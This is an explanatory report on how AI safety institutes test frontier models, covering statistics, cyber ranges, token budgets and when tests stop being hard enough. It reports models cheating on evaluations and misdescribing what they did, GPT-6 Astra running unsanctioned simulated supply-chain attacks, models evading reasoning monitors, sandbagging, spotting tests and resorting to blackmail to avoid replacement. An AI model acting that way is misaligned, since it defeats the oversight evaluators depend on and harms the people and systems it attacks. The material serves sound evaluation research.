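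Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can do something, but they give only a rough idea of how often. A 95% Wilson interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of plausible success rates. For k successes in n attempts, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, its ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Model | Range | Completed attacks | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
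| Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |

The intervals for three and six successes overlap from 31% to 60%, so the two versions of Mythos Preview could be equally good at The Last Ones. Overlap alone does not rule out a real difference, but a direct comparison also suggests that the gap could be due to chance. If nine successes were distributed at random among twenty attempts, two groups of ten would differ by at least three successes about 37% of the time. The results on Cooling Tower also favour the newer version, so the institute was probably right to call it stronger, though how much stronger is unclear.

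Testers would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of telling a true success rate of 30% from one of 60%. That would cost about $3,600 per version at the roughly $85 that AISI reported for a full attempt with Claude Opus 4.6. A government could afford this even if Mythos Preview costs several times as much, so a shortage of time or computing capacity is a better reason than cost to stop at ten attempts.

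For many decisions, whether the model succeeded at all matters more than its exact success rate, because an attacker can try again. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time. On a real network, failed attempts might alert the defenders and reduce the attacker's chances.

Like Zero Energy, these ranges had no human defenders. They also lacked ordinary defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It started with access to the network, and the designers had made sure that the ranges could be completed. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems by itself, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive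 cyber within reach of novices*, a study for the research organisation RAND, argue that tests now need active defenders. They add that such tests are much harder and more expensive to build, and that the results depend on how good the defenders are.

In April, Mythos Preview did not complete the Cooling Tower range. The institute's testers noted that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so they had learned little about its skill with industrial equipment. A month later, they reported that the newer version had completed the range.

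### Joint tests before release, and American tests after it

The British and American institutes published their first joint results on 19 November 2024, for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They ran "separate but complementary tests" of biological, cyber, software and safety capabilities, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024). The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explains the methods at length, and part of an appendix describes how the American team built its automatic grader. The institutes published their results for OpenAI's o1 on 18 December.

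Both institutes tested the models before release, but the public saw their findings only four weeks after release for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13 days after for o1. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the company's own safety report, mentions that the institutes had tested "a version of" the model but leaves out their results, so on release day customers had only OpenAI's account. The developers could still have used the institutes' findings earlier, since the British institute aims to report to a company before the company deploys a model.

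In the United States, CAISI can test an open-weight model on its own servers once the developer has published the weights. It doesn't need permission, and the developer can't record the questions. CAISI has no release date to meet, but its results come too late to do more than help others prepare.

| Model | Release | Public results | Interval | Published work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 22 October 2024 | 19 November 2024 | 28 days | Joint technical report, four areas |
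| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 18 December 2024 | 13 days | Joint technical report |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | About a month at most | Nine tests in five areas |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 8 July 2026 (date on the cover) | 22 days or more | Abilities, safeguards and agent security |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 days | One test of writing attacks and one cyber range |

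The interval for GLM-5.2 is uncertain because the report's cover is dated 8 July, but the report gives the market value of the model's developer on 17 July. CAISI must have added at least that figure later, so it finished the report after the date on the cover.

The DeepSeek evaluation shows why a government might repeat tests a developer has already run. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) fixed its own set of tests before seeing the results and included two that developers could not have trained on. It found that V4 Pro performed at the level of GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

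CAISI reached this figure with item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered different questions. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task from the models' successes and failures. A model's chance of solving a task is then 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI gives equal weight to hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. AISI put the same model only five months behind on its short cyber tasks. The two figures describe different skills, so a minister who heard only one could misjudge how much time defenders have.

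CAISI's findings have also changed quickly. In its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, in September 2025, CAISI reported that they cost more and performed worse than American models. By May 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests. CAISI evaluated another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in the month of its release.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a more detailed evaluation, at 21 pages. It covers attempts to bypass the model's safeguards and to hijack it through hidden instructions in emails, documents and calendar entries. The testers also repeated two of the developer's own tests to check that they had set the model up correctly. The setup affected the results, as scores on the mathematics tests were 5–10% lower without a prompt that the developer recommended.

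In its longer evaluation, CAISI sent GLM-5.2 a list of openly malicious hacking requests, and the model refused most of them. But it never refused when the testers gave it the practical job of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A short evaluation could easily have included only the list, which would have made the safeguards look much stronger than they were.

### When a rough answer is good enough

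A fast, rough assessment is better than a thorough one when people have to act before the thorough one could be ready. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared four days before Moonshot AI's deadline for publishing the weights, so defenders knew roughly what to expect before anyone could download the model. If a more thorough report had come out a month later instead, they would have had to guess until then.

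A rough test can also settle a comparison when the difference is very large. The test of Kimi K3 on the Chrome browser covered 41 known flaws. NIST reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running any code the attacker likes on the victim's machine, while the strongest models did so for 20 flaws on average. More attempts would have given a more precise figure but would hardly have changed the conclusion that Kimi K3 was well behind.

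In the same assessment, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts. That one success was enough to show that an open-weight model could carry out the whole attack, which only closed models had done before. If it had failed all ten times, the Wilson interval would still have included success rates of up to 28%. An institute can therefore report a dangerous success as soon as it has checked that the success is genuine, but it should take longer before reporting that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

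Slower tests are worth waiting for when their results would lead people to relax safeguards. Suppose a developer wants to remove a filter on biology questions because its model seems to offer beginners no real help. Question sets cannot establish that, and a mistake could be very serious, so the developer should keep the filter until an uplift study is complete. Waiting does little harm here because the filter stays in place. Delay is much more harmful when attackers are catching up, because extra testing uses up the time defenders have to prepare.

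An institute can also publish a rough result first and follow it with a better one. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 on the same basis as other open models once the weights were available. The risk is that nobody replaces the rough figure. In May, CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on a set of hacking challenges at 32%, based on only some of the tasks. The same estimate was still in the comparison table of CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 that summer.

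### How haste shows in a report

The clearest sign of haste in these evaluations is missing tests. The Kimi K3 assessment based the model's overall cyber score on a single test, while the other models' scores drew on several. The testers ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. In the DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI left one test out of the cost comparison after technical problems with the American model. The institutes called the Kimi K3 results preliminary and gave that model's score a wider margin of error. They disclosed all of these gaps, so readers can make allowances for them.

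Rushed testing is more of a problem when the report doesn't disclose it. One warning sign is a success rate given without the number of attempts. Another is a report that omits the model's version or how much computing it could use. A conclusion that covers more than the tests did is also a warning sign, such as calling a model harmless after testing only its hacking skills.

Small differences between models' scores may also be misleading. CAISI's own report gave GLM-5.2 21.4% on the Chrome test, while the joint assessment gave it 24%, possibly because the testers set up the test differently. A gap of two or three points between rival models on this test could therefore come from the testing rather than the models.

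NIST updated the Kimi K3 page on 12 August, almost three weeks after publishing it, but did not explain there what changed, so readers cannot tell whether the update reflects haste or care. A dated note of each change would let people who had already acted on the results see whether they needed to reconsider. An institute that prepares its tests in advance could also publish the list of planned tests with each report, without secret details, so that readers could see which ones it had not had time to run.

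## Finding abilities and behaviour that a quick test misses

An institute can run every test it planned and still misjudge a model. The model's score may be lower or higher than its real ability. Even when the score is accurate, the institute can't tell from it what else the model did while working out its answer.

### Abilities that a test fails to bring out

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. Testers who ask a question once, in plain words, usually see less than a determined user would, because the user can rephrase the request, connect the model to other software and let it check its own work. A missing tool can hide an ability altogether. For instance, a model that can't run code can't test an attack program it has written, so it can't correct its mistakes.

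The UK institute has a post-training team that tries to bring out a model's best performance. Post-training is the stage after a model has learned from large amounts of text, when developers shape its behaviour. Specialists can rewrite a model's instructions, train it further or improve its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and prompts it to continue. The institute also offered a bounty for new scaffolding in November 2024 and published a protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025. Without a protocol, testers may put more effort into one model than another and mistake the result for a difference in ability.

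Testers can also go too far and teach a model skills it did not have, for example by training it on hundreds of hacking tasks. A sensible limit is what a realistic attacker could do. Tests of an open-weight model should include further training, because anyone can do it, but most people who attack with a closed model have only prompts and tools. Realistic testing can also be dangerous. AISI uses internet access and disabled filters to see what a model can really do, and both were central to the institute's own testing incident.

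Elicitation would also fail if a model did badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025, the institute published a comparison of ten methods for detecting sandbagging. Poor elicitation, whatever its cause, becomes visible when customers get a released model to do something testers had reported it could not do.

### The effect of a cap on computing

Testers have to stop a model at some point, usually by capping the tokens it may use. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. AISI then studied the question more widely and summarised the results in *More compute, more capability*. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical details.

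The researchers ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five public sets of tasks. Each model tried each task ten times, with a cap of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. It could submit many answers per attempt, and in half of the attempts it received feedback on whether each one was correct. The researchers also reanalysed existing cyber results, with caps of 50 million tokens for short tasks and 100 million for The Last Ones, which brought the total to 12 models.

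On the short cyber tasks, success rose steadily with the token budget. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some of these took up to 50 million. All ten models tested on these tasks were still improving when they reached the cap, so the tests did not measure their full ability even with the larger budget.

A token cap affects the hardest tasks most, because the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. No model completed The Last Ones, a task that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. Under the 2.5 million cap that the institute had previously used for short cyber tasks, every model would have seemed unable to complete it.

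The token cap also changes a model's estimated time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. At the 80% success rate AISI used, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

Progress also looked faster with the larger token budget, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper. The institute had earlier estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months with the smaller budget. If that rate also held for the past year, the steeper trend would mean a doubling about every three months.

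Each rate applies to an attacker with a particular budget, so neither is the true one. But few criminals would give up on a valuable target after spending only the smaller budget. At the price per token of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, 2.5 million tokens cost about $6 and 50 million cost about $115.

Outside hacking, the case for larger budgets is uneven. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that evaluators typically publish with their own:

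| Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 percentage points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 percentage points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 percentage points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 percentage points |
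| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points on its own scale |

The gains on the two software tests are small partly because their usual token budgets are already large. Performance on them rose by about 25% as the budget increased from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. Extra tokens made almost no difference on medical conversations.

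Telling a model whether its answer is right can also inflate its score. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts raised the score by 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. The feedback is realistic for hacking, where an attacker can see whether a break-in worked. Someone who asks a model about chemistry usually can't tell whether the answer is right until an experiment succeeds or fails, so a test with feedback could exaggerate the danger.

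According to METR (2026), a single score is good enough when further spending hardly changes it, but the measure has to account for spending when more of it still brings large gains. Brown argues in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* for publishing curves that show how performance changes with the amount of computing used, and for revising developers' safety frameworks to match. The UK institute now tests frontier models at several budgets and is trying to define the smallest budget that gives an informative result.

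Large token budgets make it harder to test models quickly. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes a full evaluation with five runs on each of 107 tasks and up to 50 million tokens per run, or almost 27 billion tokens if every run reaches the cap. The study found that 20 runs capped at 1 million tokens were enough to distinguish one generation of models from the next, but it remained hard to predict which tasks a new model would solve for the first time. Runs with small token budgets can therefore help an institute rank models quickly, but they are a poor way to find new abilities.

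### Scores that are too high

A model can also score well by breaking the rules of a test. In the UK institute's capture-the-flag tasks, the rules limit what the model may attack to find the hidden text. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defined cheating as a forbidden or out-of-scope action that a model takes to reach its goal by an unintended route. The definition does not require an intention to deceive. Staff used another language model to search the records of the runs for attempts to cheat.

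All five models broke the rules in some runs without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports 475 runs per model. The table adds 95% Wilson intervals calculated from these figures.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat | 95% Wilson interval |
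|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) | 11–18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 10–16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 9–15% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 7–12% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 6–11% |

The intervals assume the runs are independent, so the real uncertainty is greater if models made several attempts at the same task. GPT-5.4 probably broke the rules more often than Mythos Preview, but the differences between OpenAI's three models could easily be due to chance. The institute found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it broke the rules, and thinks developers' training methods have a large influence. It treats all the rates as lower bounds because the automated search may have missed some cases.

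An attempt to cheat distorts the score only if it succeeds and nobody notices. Suppose a model finds the hidden text in 50 of 100 runs but breaks the rules in 10 of those 50. Its success rate is 50% if testers count all 50 as successes and 40% if they count the 10 as failures. The second figure may be too low, because the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. Testers can check this by closing the loophole and repeating the runs.

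Staff at the institute read the records of all its published capability evaluations to check for cheating, and they know of no case in which it raised a reported result. According to the institute, cheating did significantly affect METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading the records takes time, which testers may not have before a release.

Asking the models doesn't replace this work, because their answers did not reliably disclose what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much more help. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of the cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40%.

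### Action that nobody asked for

During a test, an AI system can take actions that could harm people outside it without changing its score. In 2026, AI systems from several developers attacked real organisations when they were supposed to be completing a cybersecurity test. The UK institute (AISI) therefore examined whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would do something similar, and published the results on 28 September in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

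The institute tested the model before its public release. It asked the model to complete a cyber evaluation and used other language models to simulate everything the model interacted with, so no action reached a real system. OpenAI's filters against such activity were off.

GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, reaching its target through software that the target relied on. Nobody had asked for this, and the software was outside the scope of the test. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

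The headline figure is harder to interpret because GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Some of these runs may therefore measure how the model handles a vague answer more than whether it ignores a clear limit. The institute also tried clearer instructions, which limited the model to a list of local systems. The model still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets, which is better evidence that it disregards limits.

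The result shows that GPT-6 Astra can behave this way under these conditions, and the institute considers the behaviour possible outside a simulation too. The 29.2% rate does not measure how often it happens in normal use, because most people don't ask a model to carry out a hacking exercise, the public version has its filters on, and the institute chose a situation in which earlier models were known to have misbehaved.

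The institute's main reservation is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. This could bias the result in either direction, since a model might be more careful if it suspected a test or less careful if it concluded that nothing was real. Such signs are hard to hide. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name despite precautions. The comparison between models is somewhat more reliable than the rates themselves because all three faced similar conditions, but some may have noticed the simulation more readily than others.

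OpenAI reported that, in its own alignment evaluations, GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. A model can still behave worse in one situation while behaving better in most others. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI updated it to note that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

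Researchers have argued before about what such staged tests show. In an Anthropic study, models resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes one of the researchers, who said the team had closed off the model's other options until the harmful one was "optimal". He added that the model could still have accepted being replaced. Another said they had always made it very clear that the study was a stress test and did not represent normal use. A stress test can justify precautions such as closer monitoring, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how often they will be needed.

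### Reading transcripts and leaving time to explore

Testers can find many of these errors by reading transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did during a run. A transcript can show that a model ran out of tokens, lacked a tool or broke a rule, none of which is visible in the score. It can also reveal a faulty test. In one of the UK institute's evaluations, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible to pass honestly.

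The July study alone produced 2,375 transcripts, so people need software to decide which ones to read closely. The UK institute has released two free programs for this, Inspect Scout and Transect. CAISI built its own tool to search its past evaluations for cheating. These tools need to examine a model's actions as well as its reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade monitors that read their reasoning, although mostly when researchers told them to try.

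A quick test will also usually miss rare behaviour because it includes too few runs, however carefully someone reads the transcripts. If a model does something in a share p of its runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in ten runs, and about a 95% chance in 300.

Institutes should also leave time for testing without a fixed list of questions, including probing by experts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a more open test in which staff had not planted a way in, unlike in The Last Ones. The models had to find their own, and they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built tools to do it. Staff had not seen this behaviour before.

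Exploration is hard to reconcile with fixing the plan before seeing the data. Someone who looks at enough transcripts will find something odd by chance, and two experts who explore freely will not produce comparable results. The solution is to report exploratory findings separately and then test them on fresh runs. If time is short, an institute can publish a serious finding before retesting it, labelled as unconfirmed.

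Zero Energy also shows why a report should describe errors in both directions. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts. This gives a Wilson interval of 76–100%, which accounts only for chance. The model might have done better still with improved scaffolding or a human helper. However, Help Net Security reports that a configuration mistake let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones, and that staff had turned off one of Windows' security features for technical reasons. The result may therefore overstate what the model could do against the network as designed.

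Testers can come closer to an upper bound on a model's abilities by showing that more computing power no longer raises its score and that a separate team, free to use its own methods, could not get a higher one.

### Dangers that nobody has imagined

An institute arguably cannot look for behaviour it has not imagined. The September test supports this view, because the institute designed it after the behaviour had caused real incidents. According to Help Net Security, the institute calls detecting new kinds of failure an "urgent and open technical question".

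The objection is correct about tests written for a particular danger, but an institute can still notice a behaviour sooner after it first occurs. Testers can specify which actions a task requires and have software flag everything else. They need to know what normal work on the task looks like, but they do not have to imagine the danger in advance. They will get many false alarms, since a capable model often solves a problem in a harmless way that nobody expected.

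Staff can also search old transcripts for a newly noticed behaviour to find out when it first appeared and which models share it. The UK institute published rates for three models about two months after the incidents of July 2026. It was slower with cheating, which others had reported in frontier models more than a year before the institute's July study.

These methods can't detect harm that leaves no trace in a test. A chatbot that slowly makes its users more dependent on it may never take a forbidden action, and a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test will leave clean transcripts. In such cases the first warning comes from outside, as it did in July, when Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible. An institute that had tested the model involved could then reread its transcripts to find out whether its staff had missed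 early signs of the behaviour or the tests had never given the model an occasion to show it.

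## Keeping the tests hard enough as models improve

A test also loses its value when models get too good at it. Institutes have to replace a test before models pass everything in it, so they need some idea of how fast models will improve.

### Time horizons and saturation

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the international network's first joint guidance, calls a test "saturated" when it no longer helps to tell high-scoring models apart. A test that every model fails is just as uninformative. A useful test therefore contains tasks of varying difficulty, including some that are too hard for the best current model.

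A percentage score doesn't show how much harder a model's work has become, because it depends on the mix of tasks. METR, a non-profit research group, measures difficulty by human working time instead. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

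P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(β·log₂(t/h)))

Here P is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6 for its main suite, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. With that β, a model's 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon.

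A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. The model's even chance of success is an average across two-hour tasks, and its chance on any one of them can be very different. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. The measure also makes sense only where longer tasks are harder for models, so METR left a set of tasks out of its main analysis if, for most models, doubling the length raised the odds of failure by less than 28%.

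When a model completes even the longest tasks every time, evaluators can't tell at what length it would start to fail. They can put a lower limit on the length of task it can handle, but no meaningful upper limit. On 8 May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

### How fast cyber horizons doubled

The UK institute applies METR's method to its narrow cyber suite, a set of self-contained tasks such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. The institute reported that by May, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends.

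The 4.7-month estimate is for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time with at most 2.5 million tokens. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 had put the best models at over an hour by the middle of that year, but it used a 50% success rate. The two figures are roughly consistent if a model's horizon at 50% is about five times its horizon at 80%, since 16 minutes would then correspond to 80 minutes.

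The suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt, and did the same with the sixth once the institute removed the token cap. Without the cap, models succeeded so often that the institute could no longer calculate a horizon. The cap kept the suite usable, although it also hides some of a model's ability, as McFadyen and colleagues showed.

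The institute had timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the others. It had few timings for the six longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models. The trend was also based on few models, although the 4.7-month figure stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them was left out. The institute said its curve was neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and it did not know whether the two new models reflected a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

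METR's software tasks showed a similar doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. This makes it less likely that the speed was specific to the British tasks, but the two groups had tested many of the same models, so their results are not fully independent.

### When to commission the next test

Suppose the hardest tasks in a suite are M times as long as the best model's current horizon, and the horizon doubles every D months. The horizon will match the length of the hardest tasks after D × log₂M months. If M is eight, that takes three doublings, or 24 months at the institute's first rate and about 14 at its second.

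An institute needs new tests ready before then. If a new suite takes as long to build as Zero Energy did, and calibrating it against human experts adds a month, the lead time is six months. For the suite to stay useful for a year after delivery, its tasks must be 2^(18/D) times as long as the horizon on the day work starts, because models will keep improving during the six months of work as well as the year of use.

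| Doubling time | Room in a suite with tasks eight times the horizon | Latest start for a replacement | Length of new tasks, relative to the horizon at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 24 months | Month 18 | 5 times |
| 4.7 months | 14 months | Month 8 | 14 times |
| 3 months | 9 months | Month 3 | 64 times |

The last row uses the approximate rate for recent models with a larger token budget. At that rate, an institute would have to order the next suite almost as soon as it received the current one.

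Underestimating the rate of progress is worse than overestimating it. If an institute expected a doubling every 8 months and the true figure was 4.7, it would start work in month 18, four months after models had exhausted the old suite, and would have no adequate test for another six months. An institute that starts too early builds some tasks that no model can yet do, but those tasks become informative later. It is therefore safer to plan for the fastest rate the evidence supports, and to start before the deadline, because estimates become less precise as models approach the top of a suite.

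Even that might not have been enough for the UK institute. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, the longest task in the suite was 45 times Sonnet 4.5's horizon. The horizon would have to double 5.5 times to match it, which would take 44 months at the first rate and 26 at the second. Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the best model at hacking, but even if the best model's horizon was four times as long, the remaining doublings would take 28 months at the first rate or 16 at the second, and models reached the top of the suite in less than eight.

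### Ways to make tests harder

The most direct solution is to write longer tasks. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes work on new tasks because models could already do many of the old ones, most of which took people eight hours or less. In January 2026, METR released a suite with 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, up from 14. METR's next *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period up to February, calls the larger suite "now nearly saturated".

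Longer tasks also take longer to calibrate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR had human timings for only five of the 31 long tasks, one fewer than in the smaller suite. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), extrapolated its trend to predict that AI would reach tasks of a working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Timing three experts on each of 20 such tasks would take five years of skilled labour. Evaluators will probably rely more and more on estimates of difficulty for long tasks, where accurate figures matter most.

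A cyber range is harder in a different way, because the model has to combine many skills in one attack. It also measures partial progress, so it can remain useful after the first model completes it. In July 2026, NIST reported that at least four closed models had completed a range called The Last Ones, the best of them in seven of ten attempts. The range still distinguished the leading American models, which reached step 28.5 of 32 on average, from Kimi K3, which reached step 17.

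However, each range represents a single scenario and takes months to build. The UK institute had only two in May 2026, too few to calculate a time horizon. It planned to build more and to improve the existing ones, partly by adding active defences. These defences should make an old range difficult again, though results from before and after the change will not be comparable.

Testers can also break a feared ability into parts and test each one separately, which helps when the full ability is too dangerous to test or still beyond any model. RepliBench, a set of 20 tests by the UK institute, does this for self-replication, an AI system's ability to copy itself to other computers. The parts include obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto a new machine and keeping it running there. On 11 of the tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of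 the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%, according to the institute. They were best at early steps such as acquiring money and computing power, and worst at copying themselves and keeping the copies running.

These results give warning before a model can complete the whole act, but they are easy to misread. A model with a 60% chance of passing each of four stages would complete all four only 13% of the time if the stages were independent and it had one attempt at each, though retries would improve its chances. The real stages are also harder than the simplified tests, so the institute considered real self-replication unlikely to succeed.

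Outsiders can supply ideas and expertise that an institute lacks. The UK institute's November 2024 bounty covered new tests of dangerous abilities as well as scaffolding. Its first grants, of up to £200,000 each, went to 20 projects in April 2025, but they supported research on making society more resilient rather than test building. An institute can also use public tests, such as the Chrome test from Carnegie Mellon University that was used on Kimi K3.

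Institutes still need to check borrowed tests at least as carefully as their own. When METR revised its own suite, it removed 15 tasks and changed 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, models could easily cheat or the scoring was wrong. Developers may also have trained a model on a public test, deliberately or not, which raises its score without making it more capable. NAAIMES recommends keeping questions or answers private, but then outsiders can't check them for mistakes.

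The network's members have also tested models together. Japan AISI's *共同テスト演習の評価レポートが公表されました*, a notice in Japanese and English, announced reports on two exercises with participants from ten countries. One was meant to improve methods for testing language models in different languages. The other dealt with AI agents, and AISI lists leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks among its subjects. Joint exercises can show whether a test gives the same result when different teams run it, and they add languages that one institute could not cover, but they do less to make tests harder.

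Agreement among ten members also takes time. The network completed its first guidance in July 2026, 20 months after its launch. The guidance mainly covers existing automated tests and leaves out how to build new ones. It refers readers elsewhere for most questions about testing agents, where two sets of tests had just become too easy for models. The AI Security Institute said the members would give agents particular attention next.

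### Comparing this year's models with last year's

Replacing tasks makes it harder to tell whether the models have changed or only the test. When METR moved from a suite of 170 tasks to one of 228, GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55%, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%. Shifts like these shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, even though both estimates used mostly the same models. The METR researchers think the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

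Researchers re-estimated the capabilities of only 14 of the 33 models, because some of the others were no longer available, some needed major changes to the testing software, and some had never been near the frontier. An institute should therefore run its old and new tests side by side on several models while it still has access to them.

Keeping the old test unchanged avoids this problem but can lead evaluators to underestimate newer models. The UK institute held its cap at 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over time, and its estimates increasingly understated what the newest ones could do. According to the network's guidance, evaluators should always grade answers the same way, but may adapt prompts and settings to each model if they want to know the most it can do.

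CAISI's use of item response theory partly solves this problem. The method puts all tasks and models on one scale, so new tasks can replace old ones as long as enough models have attempted both, though the reliability of the results is limited by that overlap.

An institute would probably do best to keep a small, fixed set of tasks to track the trend and a changing set to find the limits of the newest models. If it can't maintain both, it can follow the French institute's advice to ask first which decision the work will inform. For example, it would need the changing set to warn hospitals this month about what the newest model can do, but the fixed set would be more useful for planning a budget for the next three years.

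### The *Frontier AI Trends Report* a year later

In December 2025 the UK institute published its first public analysis of trends, drawing on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. It found rapid improvement in every area it tested. On software tasks that take a person an hour, models succeeded more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023. People without scientific training had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure for recovering a virus if they used a frontier model as well as the internet.

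In biology, every frontier model the institute tested was better than human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, so comparing them with experts no longer distinguished one model from another. The institute planned to test harder scientific work, such as designing experiments and predicting their outcomes.

| Finding in December 2025 | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| The length of cyber tasks that models could do doubled roughly every eight months | The institute's estimate fell to 4.7 months in February 2026, and two models had outrun that by May |
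| A model completed expert-level cyber tasks for the first time in 2025 | Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of attempts in April 2026 |
| Models struggled with attacks that had several stages | Mythos Preview had completed both of the institute's ranges by May 2026 |
| Experts needed ten minutes to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and over seven hours for a model released six months later | In February 2026 the institute introduced an automated attack that works against the best-defended systems |
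| Open models trailed closed ones by four to eight months | The gap was four to seven months on cyber tasks in July 2026 |

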